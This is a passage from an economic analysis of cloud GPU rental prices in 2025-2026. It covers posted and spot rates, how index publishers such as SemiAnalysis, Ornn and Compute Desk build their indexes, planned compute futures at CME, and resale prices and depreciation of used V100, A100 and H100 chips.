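| Microsoft, H100 on demand | $12.29 (July 2026) | $12.29 | 0% |
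| Nebius, H100 on demand | $2.95 (before June 2026) | $4.50 | +53% |
| Nebius, H200 on demand | $3.50 (October 2025) | $5.40 | +54% |

The first two rows show Amazon's on-demand and reserved-block prices for the same H100 machine. Between spring 2025 and August 2026, the on-demand rate nearly halved while the reserved rate rose by about a third, so an hour in a reserved block went from about a third of the on-demand rate to 75% of it. Someone who tracked only the on-demand rate would miss the increase for customers who reserved blocks.

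The price gap between Amazon and Nebius has also narrowed. Before June 2026, Amazon charged 2.3 times as much as Nebius for an H100 on demand. By October it charged 1.5 times as much, entirely because Nebius had raised its price.

### Why posted prices stay flat and then jump

When a provider fixes its price, its utilization (the share of its chips that customers are using) has to vary with demand. Suppose a neocloud charges $4.00 an hour for each H100, and customers rent 60% of its H100s in a slow month and 95% in a busy one. The provider's hourly income per chip it owns rises 58%, from $2.40 to $3.80, but a series of posted prices would show no change.

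Once nearly every chip is in use, the provider can't meet more demand by renting out idle chips. If it still keeps its price at $4.00, some customers have to wait or go elsewhere. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, a tracker of posted rates, showed that on 5 November 2026 providers marked only 30% of H100 listings as available, compared with 15% for the B200 and 10% for the B300. These percentages don't measure physical stock, and listings with an unknown status count as not available. Even so, a customer who saw a posted rate in November 2026 could not count on getting a chip at that price.

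Providers may keep prices unchanged because a stable rate helps customers plan their budgets, frequent increases might drive customers to rivals, and a cut gives up income from customers who would have paid the old rate. Amazon raised the price of its reserved blocks in July but, according to Shopifreaks, said it remained committed to fixed pricing on the alternatives.

If changing a price has these drawbacks, a provider will wait until its price is far from the one it would now choose, and then make a large change. Suppose the rate that would keep Amazon's H100s fully rented had fallen by 3% a month. A 44% cut would then make up for 19 months of decline, and the posted price would have been too high for most of that time. The date of such a cut is therefore poor evidence of when the market price fell.

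Posted prices can also lag when market prices rise. H100 contract prices had risen sharply by March 2026, but the first reported increase in Nebius's on-demand rate came in June, and Amazon's on-demand rate had not risen by October.

Zhu finds the same pattern in the posted token prices of AI models. From January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index fell by about 7% a year. Adjusted for the models' capability, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Half of that decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when better models went on sale at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. The adjusted index did not fall between January and July 2026. Chip rents were rising for much of that time, but it isn't possible to tell from the data whether they kept the index from falling.

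### Medians built from listings

Most price trackers combine many providers' posted rates into a median, the middle value when the prices are in order. One extreme listing hardly affects the median, but it can rise or fall even when no provider has changed its price, because providers or chips have been added to the list or removed from it.

Sarı's tracker first takes the median of each month's weekly prices for each provider, chip and type of rental. It then takes the median across providers to get a price for each chip, and finally the median across the chips in each of three groups. Its price history covers 17 chip models and 86 providers since July 2024, and excludes negotiated contracts.

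The median hourly price of the newest chips rose 157%, from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips from about 2020 to 2023, including the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, or 8.5% a year. The median for the oldest chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

The 157% increase comes mostly from a change in which chips are on the list. The newest group contains four chips. In November 2026, the median price was $7.99 for Nvidia's B200, $9.32 for its B300, $2.92 for AMD's MI300X and $0.72 for the RTX 5090, Nvidia's card for gamers. The group's median of $5.45 is the midpoint of the middle two prices, those of the MI300X and the B200, and isn't close to the price of any of the four chips.

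The next table holds each chip's price at its November 2026 level and changes only which chips are in the group.

| Chips in the group | Group median |
|---|---|
| MI300X | $2.92 |
| MI300X, RTX 5090 | $1.82 |
| MI300X, RTX 5090, B200 | $2.92 |
| MI300X, RTX 5090, B200, B300 | $5.45 |
| MI300X, B200, B300 | $7.99 |

Adding the B300 to the third group raises the median by 87%, although no chip has become more expensive. Removing the RTX 5090 from the full group then raises it by another 46%. The MI300X was probably the only one of the four available to rent in October 2024. If so, its price rose 38%, from $2.12 to $2.92, about a quarter of the group's increase.

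Group medians can also hide price changes. The H100's price of $3.92 is above its group's median of $1.60, so the median would not change if the H100's price doubled and the other prices stayed the same.

A median for a single chip avoids this problem but still depends on which providers are in the sample. In October 2026, posted rates for the H100 included $6.88 at Amazon, $6.16 at CoreWeave, $4.50 at Nebius, and $3.99 at both Lambda and Runpod. The median of these five rates is $4.50. If the tracker adds Google at $11.06 and Microsoft at $12.29, the median rises 37% to $6.16. If it instead adds the Vast.ai host at $1.68 and Lium, whose H100 median was $1.79 in November, the median falls 11% to $3.99.

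Such wide gaps between providers are normal. On 5 November, posted rates for the H200 ranged from $2.09 at Beam to $13.78 at Microsoft. Differences in which providers were sampled probably also explain some of the gap between Sarı's H100 median of $3.92 for November and the $3.53 that EconoTimes reported for mid-October.

The same caution applies to comparisons between types of rental. Sarı's median for reserved H100s is $3.26, 17% below the on-demand median, but the two medians come from different sets of providers, and the reserved median mixes commitments of different lengths. The hyperscalers' three-year discounts are better evidence of what a customer saves by committing, because each is calculated from prices at the same company.

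A tracker can reduce the problem with a matched-model index that follows each provider separately. This keeps new entrants from moving the index, but it misses the saving when customers switch to a cheaper newcomer. Weighting by revenue would help too, because a small marketplace would then count for less than Amazon. *Appendix F Pricing*, part of a British inquiry into the cloud market, weighted products by revenue when it examined price changes from 2018 to 2022. Independent trackers rarely have the sales figures to do the same.

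Despite these weaknesses, the listings are useful for checking the earlier comparison between the B300 and the H100. In a new server, a B300 costs 1.68 times as much as an H100. Rented on demand, it costs 2.1 times as much at Nebius and 2.4 times as much by Sarı's medians. The gain in performance per dollar from switching to the B300 is therefore 1.3 to 1.4 times as large at purchase prices as at these rental prices. The factor was 1.6 with Amazon's reserved blocks, so the size of the gap depends on the provider, but the gain is larger at purchase prices in all three comparisons.

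### Spot prices

Spot prices are the most volatile published prices. Amazon originally sold its spare servers through a kind of auction. According to Byrne and colleagues, customers named a price and received servers if these were available and nobody else had offered more. In a simple auction with 100 spare servers, the price would be about the hundredth-highest bid. If regular customers took 40 of those servers, the price would rise to about the sixtieth-highest bid.

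Amazon did not disclose how it turned the bids into a price. Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues at the Technion analysed prices from the market's first years and concluded that bids usually did not set the price. Amazon seemed to be using a hidden minimum price that changed at random within a narrow range. Early spot prices are therefore weak evidence of what customers were willing to pay.

In late 2017, Amazon stopped requiring bids and began to adjust spot prices gradually, in line with longer-term supply and demand. A chart that spans the change will therefore show prices fluctuating less, even if the market itself did not become more stable.

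Even with gradual adjustment, the price of leftover capacity tends to swing more than other prices, because small changes in regular demand cause large changes in what is left over. If a provider has K chips and regular customers use D of them, the spare capacity is S = K − D. When regular use rises by 1%, spare capacity falls by

(D / S) × 1%.

With 900 of 1,000 chips in regular use, the ratio of regular use to spare capacity (D/S) is 9, so a 1% rise in regular use reduces spare capacity by 9%. At 95% use, the same rise reduces it by 19%. If spot customers use 2% fewer hours for each 1% increase in price, the spot price would have to rise by about 4.5% in the first case and 9.5% in the second.

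Spot prices can also vary more. A provider with an idle chip gains from renting it out at any price above the running cost, which was $0.50 an hour in the earlier examples. At the upper end, few customers would pay more for a spot chip, which the provider can take back, than for an on-demand one. In June 2026, Amazon's highest spot price for the H100 in Virginia was $6.80, just below the on-demand rate.

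Nebius's price list shows how low spot prices can go. Nebius calls spot rentals "preemptible", and their prices can change as often as every 15 minutes.

| Chip | On demand | Lowest spot price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $4.50 | $0.79 | 82% |
| H200 | $5.40 | $0.79 | 85% |
| B200 | $8.50 | $0.99 | 88% |
| B300 | $9.50 | $0.99 | 90% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $1.80 | $0.79 | 56% |

Nebius's lowest price, $0.79, is the same for an H200 and an RTX PRO 6000, even though the H200 costs three times as much on demand. Nebius therefore probably uses $0.79 as a minimum for a whole class of chips, and customers may pay much more when capacity is short. Sarı gives a better idea of typical discounts by comparing spot and on-demand prices for the same chip at the same provider. In November 2026, the median discount was about 46% for the two newer groups of chips and 60.5% for the oldest.

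The discount overstates the saving, because a customer loses some work each time the provider takes a chip back. If a share w of the rented hours goes to lost work and restarts, the cost of a useful hour is

spot price / (1 − w).

A 46% discount on an on-demand price of $4.00 gives a spot price of $2.16. If interruptions waste 20% of the hours, each useful hour costs $2.70, and the saving falls to about 33%. Once the wasted share exceeds the discount, a useful spot hour costs more than an on-demand hour. Interruptions will probably become more frequent in a shortage, so the cost of a useful hour can rise even when the quoted spot price stays the same.

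Changes in how providers quote spot prices can also distort the trend. In October 2025, Nebius charged a single rate of $1.45 an hour for a preemptible H200. A year later it listed the price as "from $0.79". The second figure is 46% lower, although the on-demand rate rose by 54% over the same year. Because the first figure is a fixed price and the second is the lowest possible price, comparing them can't show whether spot customers were paying more or less.

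## Indexes of rental contracts and transactions

Posted rates leave out most of the rental market. According to SemiAnalysis, most GPU rentals run for six months or longer at privately negotiated prices. Several companies therefore publish rental indexes based on surveys, completed deals or large collections of quotes. These indexes can differ widely. Between October 2025 and March 2026, one SemiAnalysis index of H100 rents rose 38% while another barely changed.

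### How the main indexes work

Every month, SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 neoclouds, buyers and sellers about the price of a one-year H100 contract. It publishes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The $1.70 for October 2025 and the $2.35 for March 2026 are the midpoints of these ranges. SemiAnalysis checks the answers against transaction data and deals it helps arrange.

The survey includes negotiated prices that never appear online. Because it tracks a single contract length, a shift towards longer contracts doesn't change the index. But it leaves out the largest deals, in which AI labs rent 24,000 chips or more for four or five years. It also seems to measure the price of new contracts, which can move much faster than the average rent. If a neocloud has 80% of its H100s on old contracts at $2.00 an hour and renews the other 20% at $1.70, its average rent is $1.94. Renewing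 them at $2.35 instead, a 38% higher price, raises the average by only 7%, to $2.07.

SemiAnalysis also publishes an hourly composite index for the H100, A100 and B200. It collects at most one price per provider per hour from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and aggregators, and takes a mean that gives hyperscalers more weight. If a provider's price is missing, it reuses the last one for a limited time. For the H100, it mixes in the survey results and phases in each new one gradually. SemiAnalysis also rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step, which keeps out faulty data but could delay the index's response to a real change, such as Amazon's 44% cut in June 2025.

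Silicon Data, a New York company, publishes daily indexes. *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a page on its website, lists separate H100 indexes for neoclouds and hyperscalers, so Amazon's $6.88 and a marketplace host's $1.68 need not be averaged together. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a reference guide to the neocloud series, lists specialist providers and open marketplace listings as the sources of its prices. A listing is an asking price, so this index can miss private discounts. The guide calls the prices "spot" but seems to use the term for short-term rentals in general.

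Ornn runs a trading platform for AI compute and publishes an index for each of several chips. Its prices also appear to be for short-term rentals, and they can change a lot within a month.

Compute Desk counts only privately negotiated deals. It publishes indexes for the B200, the B300 and the H100's generation, broken down by region and type of contract. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* (2026) reports that B200s rented for an average of $3.82 an hour in private deals in April 2026, 27% below the average listed rate of $5.24. The $3.82 average is based on transaction prices, but it also depends on which customers signed that month.

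All of these publishers have a financial interest in the market. SemiAnalysis sells its full data to subscribers and connects buyers with sellers. Carmen Li heads both Silicon Data and the broker Compute Exchange, and in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* she also mentions selling refurbished GPUs. The trading firm DRW backs Silicon Data, according to 金融界's *芝商所和Silicon Data拟于10月推出两项算力期货合约* (2026), and Bank of America and Citi have invested in it. Ornn plans to launch futures with the exchange operator ICE. Compute Desk has raised $45 million for price indexes, trading tools and delivery technology, according to Srinivasan's *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026).

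None of this proves that an index is biased, and it isn't obvious whether a broker gains more from high prices or low ones. But every publisher gains if traders and lenders adopt its index. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* tells lenders that very few well-constructed rental indexes exist apart from its own. That judgement deserves some caution because SemiAnalysis benefits if lenders use its index.

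### H100 rents from 2023 to early 2026

SemiAnalysis has the longest public price history. The table shows its two H100 series in dollars per hour, with the 25th-to-75th-percentile range and the midpoint for the one-year contracts.

| Period | One-year contract, range | One-year contract, midpoint | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 | 6.62 |
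| Q2 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 | 4.77 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 3.91 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.82 |
| February 2026 | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 | 2.83 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | – |

During the shortage of 2023 and early 2024, short-term rents were far above contract rents. In the second half of 2023, the composite was 2.2 times the midpoint for one-year contracts. LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) puts short-term rents even higher, at around $8 an hour in early 2024, when the one-year midpoint was $2.80. Part of the gap exists because the composite gives more weight to hyperscalers, which charge more than neoclouds. The rest is probably the premium customers paid to get chips at short notice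 without a commitment.

From the second half of 2023 to October 2025, the one-year midpoint fell by about 24% a year and the composite by about 34% a year. The composite also reacted more to posted prices. It fell 16% between the second quarter of 2025 and July, probably in large part because of Amazon's price cut in June, while the one-year midpoint fell only 5%.

From October 2025 to March 2026, the midpoint of the one-year contract range rose 38%, while the composite fell 1%. The rise in contract prices is unlikely to be noise, because the bottom of the March range, $2.00, is above the top of the October range.

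The composite probably missed the increase because many of its inputs are prices that providers seldom change. On-demand H100s were sold out in SemiAnalysis' data from February, so some of the quoted prices were for chips that customers could no longer rent. The survey is one of the composite's inputs, but SemiAnalysis doesn't disclose the survey's weight, and phasing it in gradually would delay its effect on the composite.

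From the second half of 2023 to March 2026, H100 rents fell by 9% a year measured by one-year contracts, or by 30% a year measured by the composite. Both figures use data from the same publisher.

Even the contract index doesn't quite match SemiAnalysis' own account of the market. The company wrote that one-year prices passed $2.00 by late January, rose another 15–20% by mid-to-late February and were heading for a similar rise by the end of March. Those increases would have brought prices to between $2.65 and $2.88, but the index's midpoint for April was $2.40. Prices may have risen first in the most expensive deals, or the March increase may have been smaller than SemiAnalysis expected.

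### Rents later in 2026

Ornn's H100 price reached $2.94 on 25 May, which LeoDex describes as a record, and then fell by between 3% and 9%. It rose above the May price in early September. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reports a price of $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier.

The 22% monthly increase depends on which days are compared, because the price ranged from the mid-$2s to above $3 within those 30 days. The increase from the May peak was 12%.

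The unnamed transaction index that EconoTimes reported at $2.74 on 16 October must have been about $2.62 in mid-September. A single day's reading is weak evidence of a trend, because either this index was Ornn's and H100 rents fell by a fifth in nine days, or it was another company's and two measures of short-term H100 rents were probably far apart in the same month.

H100 rents were still rising in late November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports weekly gains for the H100 and H200 up to 28 November. That day, the implied rent was $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300.

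The best figures for early December are for the B200. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives prices from Ornn and SemiAnalysis. The next table combines them with earlier prices, in dollars per B200-hour. Ornn's March and April prices are from Tunguz (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Ornn | SemiAnalysis composite | Compute Desk, private deals |
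|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 2.31 | – | – |
| April | 4.95 (late April) | 3.68 | 3.82 |
| Early September | 6.38 | 5.52 | – |
| Early December | 8.92 | 6.62 | – |

From April to December, Ornn's price and the SemiAnalysis composite both rose 80%, so a B200 that entered service in spring rented for much more in December than when it was new. Over the last three months, however, Ornn's price rose 40% while the SemiAnalysis composite rose 20%.

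Other reports from the same weeks describe a weaker market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that SpaceX cut its rental rate for Blackwell chips in its data centres from $15.50 to about $11, and that Anthropic was handing chips back. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some AI start-ups have quietly been trying to pass their rented servers on to others. New US restrictions on serving Chinese customers also freed some capacity.

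The index publishers saw little effect from the restrictions. Charlie Shiner of Ornn told TechCrunch that on-demand rents dipped once when they began, and Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, had found no sign of weaker demand. Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, estimated that perhaps one gigawatt of computing would return to the market, and did not expect this to cause an extreme glut. One gigawatt powers about 480,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, by SemiAnalysis' rule of thumb.

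These accounts can be reconciled. Even after the cut, SpaceX charged more than either index's price for a B200, so its rate may have been moving towards the market rate. Start-ups' private sublets of servers may also be missing from an index until its publisher receives data on them. If the excess supply is real, it should appear in contract surveys and transaction data in the quarters after early 2026, before most posted rates change.

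### Why H100 rents rose

Blackwell chips do the same work as H100s at a lower cost, so until late 2025 most people in the industry expected them to push H100 rents down. But a new chip limits the rent of an old one only if renters can get the new one.

In April 2026, renters mostly couldn't switch from H100s to Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis reported that the wait for new Blackwell servers extended into June or July, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online by August or September. Most renters should have switched at that month's prices. The SemiAnalysis composite was $3.68 for a B200 and $2.82 for an H100, so the B200 cost 1.3 times as much, but the difference in speed is much larger. The B300, for example, which is also a Blackwell chip, does 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100.

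By 7 September, renting a B200 cost about 2.1 times as much as renting an H100 on Ornn's index, at $6.75 against $3.28. This was close to the ratio of the chips' speeds, as the earlier forecasts had assumed. But the forecasts were wrong about the level of Blackwell rents, which rose so much that they no longer held H100 rents down.

SemiAnalysis attributes the chip shortage mainly to demand from AI agents, to image and video generation, and to open models. Agents carry out long tasks in many steps and use far more computing than a chatbot. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was spreading quickly, and the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later.

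This explanation has the best support, because revenue grew a lot in the same months that contract prices jumped. Revenue doesn't measure GPU-hours, though, since companies can also earn more by charging more. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during 2026, although investors treat both as measures of demand for AI. Demand for chips can be strong while tokens get cheaper if customers use many more tokens.

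Tunguz links the increase to individual model releases. He writes that every major release since September 2025 came before or during a jump in B200 rents. This is weak evidence, because AI companies release models so often that a jump in almost any month would follow a release. The argument would be stronger if rents had stayed flat in the weeks without a release.

The second reason is that some new capacity arrived late. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised their prices in early 2026 by more than their own costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned their projects. The higher server prices are well documented, but the number of chips that operators held back is not, and SemiAnalysis gives no estimate of it. The total supply of chips kept growing, so delays can at most explain why it grew more slowly than demand.

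Third, customers kept the chips they had. Some AI labs renewed their H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier, and some renewals ran for four years. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for a cluster of 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers were sold out, and most had no chips of that generation coming off contract.

Renewals can greatly reduce the number of chips available to new customers. If contracts for 100 H100s expire each month and the share renewed rises from 50% to 90%, the number of chips returning to the market falls by 80%, from 50 to 10, although no chip has left service. But the evidence is anecdotal and comes from one company that was itself trying to find chips for clients. Renewals alone can't have started the shortage, because customers have little reason to keep old chips unless they expect replacements to be scarce or expensive.

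정 adds some independent support. Companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Rubin chips were reportedly turning to the H100.

The timing fits all three explanations, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. SemiAnalysis dates the first signs of strong H100 demand to late 2025, but its midpoint price for one-year contracts barely moved until January 2026. Memory prices jumped that month, and customers rented most of the remaining spare capacity in January and February.

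The difference matters for forecasts because late deliveries and precautionary renewals can reverse within months, and rents would then fall back. Demand from agents is more likely to last. Start-ups were subletting servers in December, which suggests that at least some customers had rented more than they needed.

### How far the indexes disagree

The indexes differ most in how fast prices rose in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 price climbed over three months, while its composite stayed flat. Ornn's B200 price more than doubled in about six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Li told theCUBE that on-demand prices for A100s, H100s and B200s at neoclouds had risen 15% to 20% since January. She may have spoken before Ornn's price finished rising, but the difference is still large.

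Ornn's figure for early March is the hardest to explain. At $2.31, a B200 cost less than an H100 on the SemiAnalysis composite and slightly less than an H100 on a one-year contract. In the same period, SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at Amazon. The $2.31 may come from a few cheap rentals in a thin market. If so, the 114% increase partly reflects the index rising to match rents elsewhere.

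Since April, the two indexes have differed more in level than in trend. Ornn's B200 price was 35% above the SemiAnalysis composite in April, 16% above it in early September and 35% above it in early December, when the gap was $2.30 an hour. Both show the same growth from April to December, but Ornn shows twice as much from September to December.

Compute Desk argues that the market has no agreed price. In the two months after the first private B300 deals in late February 2026, the cheaper chip switched between the B300 and the B200 four times. The B300 was cheaper on most of the days with data for both, although it has more memory and suits newer models better. The company writes that price differences in a working market would reflect contract length, region or the provider's reliability, but that buyers in this one don't know what others have paid. It thinks more deals won't solve this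 without published reference rates, standard contract terms and shared transaction data.

The spread of private prices supports the point about secrecy. The reversals between the two chips are weaker evidence, because they could come from changes in the mix of deals. The next table gives an invented example of this.

| | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | $3.60 | $3.90 |
| One-month contract | $5.00 | $5.40 |
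| Share of one-month deals | 50% | 0% |
| Average price | $4.30 | $3.90 |

The B300 costs 8% more on either contract, but its average price is 9% lower. With few deals each week, such shifts could easily reverse the order of the averages four times in two months. Compute Desk warns that its averages can swing depending on which deals close. It also sells the kind of reference price that it says is missing.

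Silicon Data answered a narrower version of the criticism in mid-2026, when Hou contrasted its steady H100 index with Ornn's volatile one. But a steadier index isn't necessarily more accurate. The SemiAnalysis composite was very steady in early 2026, while the price of new contracts rose by more than a third. Listed prices tend to change slowly, and completed short-term deals can overstate how much the prices most customers pay are changing. Comparing each index with a large set of actual contracts of the same length would be a better test, but those contracts are private.

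### Futures on rental indexes

A futures contract fixes a price today for a trade that the parties settle later. In August 2026, the exchange operator CME Group announced two futures contracts based on Silicon Data's rental indexes, one for the H100 and one for the B200. Dina (2026), in *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*, explains that each contract covers a month's rent for one GPU and that the two sides settle in cash according to the value of the index, without delivering a chip.

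*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) gives the size of a contract as 730 GPU-hours, the average number of hours in a month. Suppose an AI company buys an H100 contract at $2.60 an hour, and the index is at $3.20 when it settles. The company receives 730 × $0.60, or $438, which offsets the higher rent on one chip for a month. If the index falls to $2.00, the company pays $438 but rents the chip for less. A data-centre operator could sell the contract to protect its income.

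An earlier version of the plan, from May, used a standard unit equal to one hour of 16-bit computing on an H100, with fixed factors for converting other chips. Separate contracts for each chip work better because fixed factors can't follow changes in relative rents. On Ornn's index, a B200 cost 1.14 times as much to rent as an H200 in early March and 1.57 times as much in late April.

Futures protect a company from rising rents only if its rent moves with the index. An AI company that renewed a one-year H100 contract in March 2026 paid about $0.65 an hour more than it would have the previous October. If it had bought futures on an index that moved like the SemiAnalysis composite, it would have received nothing. Silicon Data's index apparently rose by 15% to 20%, so futures on that index would have covered part of the increase.

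CME planned to begin trading on 5 October, but it needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for futures. PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) reported on 19 August that the CFTC was asking for public comments first. Bautzer's *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. Campbell's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* then reported that approval would not come in time for an October launch.

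On 23 October, Duffy still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). By the end of that month, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Rival exchanges Architect and Nodal Exchange, which plans contracts on Compute Desk's index, were also seeking approval in mid-November. CME's contracts had apparently not started trading by early December.

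Futures trading would add information that today's indexes lack, because the prices of futures for different months form a forward curve, which shows the prices traders agree now for later rentals. If an H100 rents for $3.00 today and a contract for the same month next year trades at $2.25, traders are pricing in a fall of about 25%. A forward curve would help estimate the expected loss of value in the user-cost formula, but it wouldn't be a pure forecast, because some traders pay extra to avoid risk.

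Claims about the shape of that curve already conflict. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* discusses a post by John Arnold, a member of Meta's board, that describes computing as backwardated, meaning it costs more now than for later delivery. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that, on a curve Silicon Data estimated from existing prices, some long-term contracts cost more than on-demand rentals because some customers were desperate to secure future capacity. Traders with money at stake would test both claims.

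The test would be worth little if only speculators took part. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* argues that oil futures work because drillers, refiners and shippers use them, and that compute futures need the large cloud companies to take part too. But Don Wilson, the founder of DRW, has said that these companies benefit from opaque and bundled prices, which gives them a reason to stay away. DRW backs Silicon Data and would gain from an active market, but his claim is plausible because customers who know the going rate can bargain harder.

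Futures trading would also not resolve which index to use, because a futures price has to converge on the index specified in the contract. Given the gap between the two indexes in early December, a B200 contract that settled on Ornn's price would have paid out about $1,700 more than one that settled on the SemiAnalysis composite.

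## Resale prices and depreciation estimates

The user-cost formula includes the share of value a chip loses in a year. Resale prices show this loss, but the price of a new chip and its current rent do not. Reliable resale prices would help show whether rents and purchase prices have diverged because of expected losses in value or for another reason, such as a shortage. There is little public evidence on resale prices for AI chips.

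### Used V100s and A100s

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected eBay prices for two old Nvidia data-centre chips, the V100 with 16 GB of memory and the A100 with 40 GB. They built a cluster of 128 used V100s to test whether retired chips could still run AI models cheaply. The last row of the table shows the compound yearly loss in value, calculated from their prices.

| | V100, 16 GB | A100, 40 GB |
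|---|---|---|
| Release date | May 2018 | May 2020 |
| Launch price | $10,000 | $12,000 |
| Used price, March 2026 | $60 | $1,900 |
| Total loss | 99.4% | 84.2% |
| Average loss per year | 48% | 27% |

The total losses are approximate. The A100's loss is 81% to 87% if the starting price is Epoch AI's estimate of $10,000 to $15,000 for a bare A100. The V100's age is also uncertain. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) gives retirement dates that imply a 2017 launch, which would lower the average loss to about 44% a year.

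To describe the path between launch and 2026, Cao and colleagues fitted the curve

P(t) = P₀ e^(−(t/τ)^β),

where P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months and τ is the age at which the price has fallen to 37% of P₀. If β is 1, the chip loses the same percentage every year. If β is above 1, the yearly loss grows as the chip ages. The fitted values are τ = 48.3 and β = 2.43 for the V100, and τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66 for the A100, so Cao and colleagues conclude that depreciation accelerates.

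That conclusion is weakly supported, because the data include no resale prices from a chip's first three to four years. Bulk prices aren't available while large data centres still use the chip. The curves imply that the V100 kept 61% of its launch price after three years and the A100 kept 92%. Assuming a constant yearly percentage loss between the same launch and 2026 prices would give 14% and 39% instead. The curves fit the observed prices almost perfectly, but that doesn't show whether they are accurate for the years without price data.

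The prices Cao and colleagues paid for their own V100s also contradict the curve. They bought cards at $215 in May 2024 and $170 in July, when the curve gives about $715 and $600. A constant loss of 48% a year fits better, giving about $200 and $180. They may have got a discount for buying in bulk, whereas the eBay listings from that time were for single cards. But the $60 for March 2026 is also a bulk price, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from comparing single-card prices with a bulk price.

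The A100 curve is also unreliable for forecasting. It implies a price of about $280 by March 2027, an 86% fall in one year, which is hard to believe for a chip that still rents for more than $1 an hour. The V100 is probably also a poor guide to the A100's future price. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of CUDA, its programming software for GPUs, in August 2025, which may have pushed the V100's price down.

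Cao and colleagues also list used prices of $5,800 for the 80 GB A100, three times as much as for the 40 GB version, and $18,500 for the H100. Epoch AI estimates that a new H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, so the used price implies a loss of about 16% a year. The youngest of the three chips has therefore lost value most slowly and the oldest fastest. Depreciation may speed up with age, or the shortage of early 2026 may have supported the price of the H100 more than that of the V100. Prices from a single month can't distinguish between these explanations.

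### The A100's 57-day payback

In February 2026, A100s rented for about $1.38 an hour. At that rate, the income from continuous rental would cover the price of a $1,900 card in 57 days. Zeoli gives a range of $1.02 to $1.58 an hour for September 2026, at which it would take 50 to 78 days.

If buyers could make this profit by renting out used A100s, they would have bid up the cards' price long ago. The comparison misleads mainly because customers can't rent a $1,900 card on its own. A rental quote for "an A100" may also well refer to the 80 GB version. Some used modules, including the V100s that Cao and colleagues bought, fit only special boards. Their whole cluster cost $22,000 at March 2026 prices, of which the GPUs made up only $7,680. Boards, processors, memory and networking accounted for almost two-thirds of the total, although these parts were also second-hand.

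An owner also pays for electricity and space, and Zeoli puts these running costs at about $0.40 an hour for an A100. The next table adds the missing items one at a time, assuming that the server and network cost as much as the chip, and that customers rent the chip 70% of the time while the owner pays the running costs all the time.

| Added assumption | Investment per chip | Net income per hour owned | Payback |
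|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GB card, always rented | $1,900 | $1.38 | 57 days |
| 80 GB card instead | $5,800 | $1.38 | 175 days |
| Server and network | $11,600 | $1.38 | 350 days |
| Running costs of $0.40 | $11,600 | $0.98 | 493 days |
| Rented 70% of the time | $11,600 | $0.57 | 854 days |

Even 854 days is optimistic, because it assumes the rent never falls. Zeoli estimates that A100 rents have fallen by 18% a year since 2020. If they kept falling at that rate, the owner in the last row would collect only about $9,400 before the rent stopped covering the running costs, and would have to sell the hardware to recover the rest.

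A cloud provider probably also couldn't buy many A100s at $1,900. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, points out that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts. Used cards are riskier too. Cao and colleagues stress-tested theirs, removed the weak ones and kept 10% more GPUs than they needed. Resale prices can therefore be low while rents are high.

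### Three meanings of depreciation

Much of the disagreement about how fast AI chips lose value arises because people use "depreciation" to mean three different things: an accounting rule, physical failure and a fall in market value.

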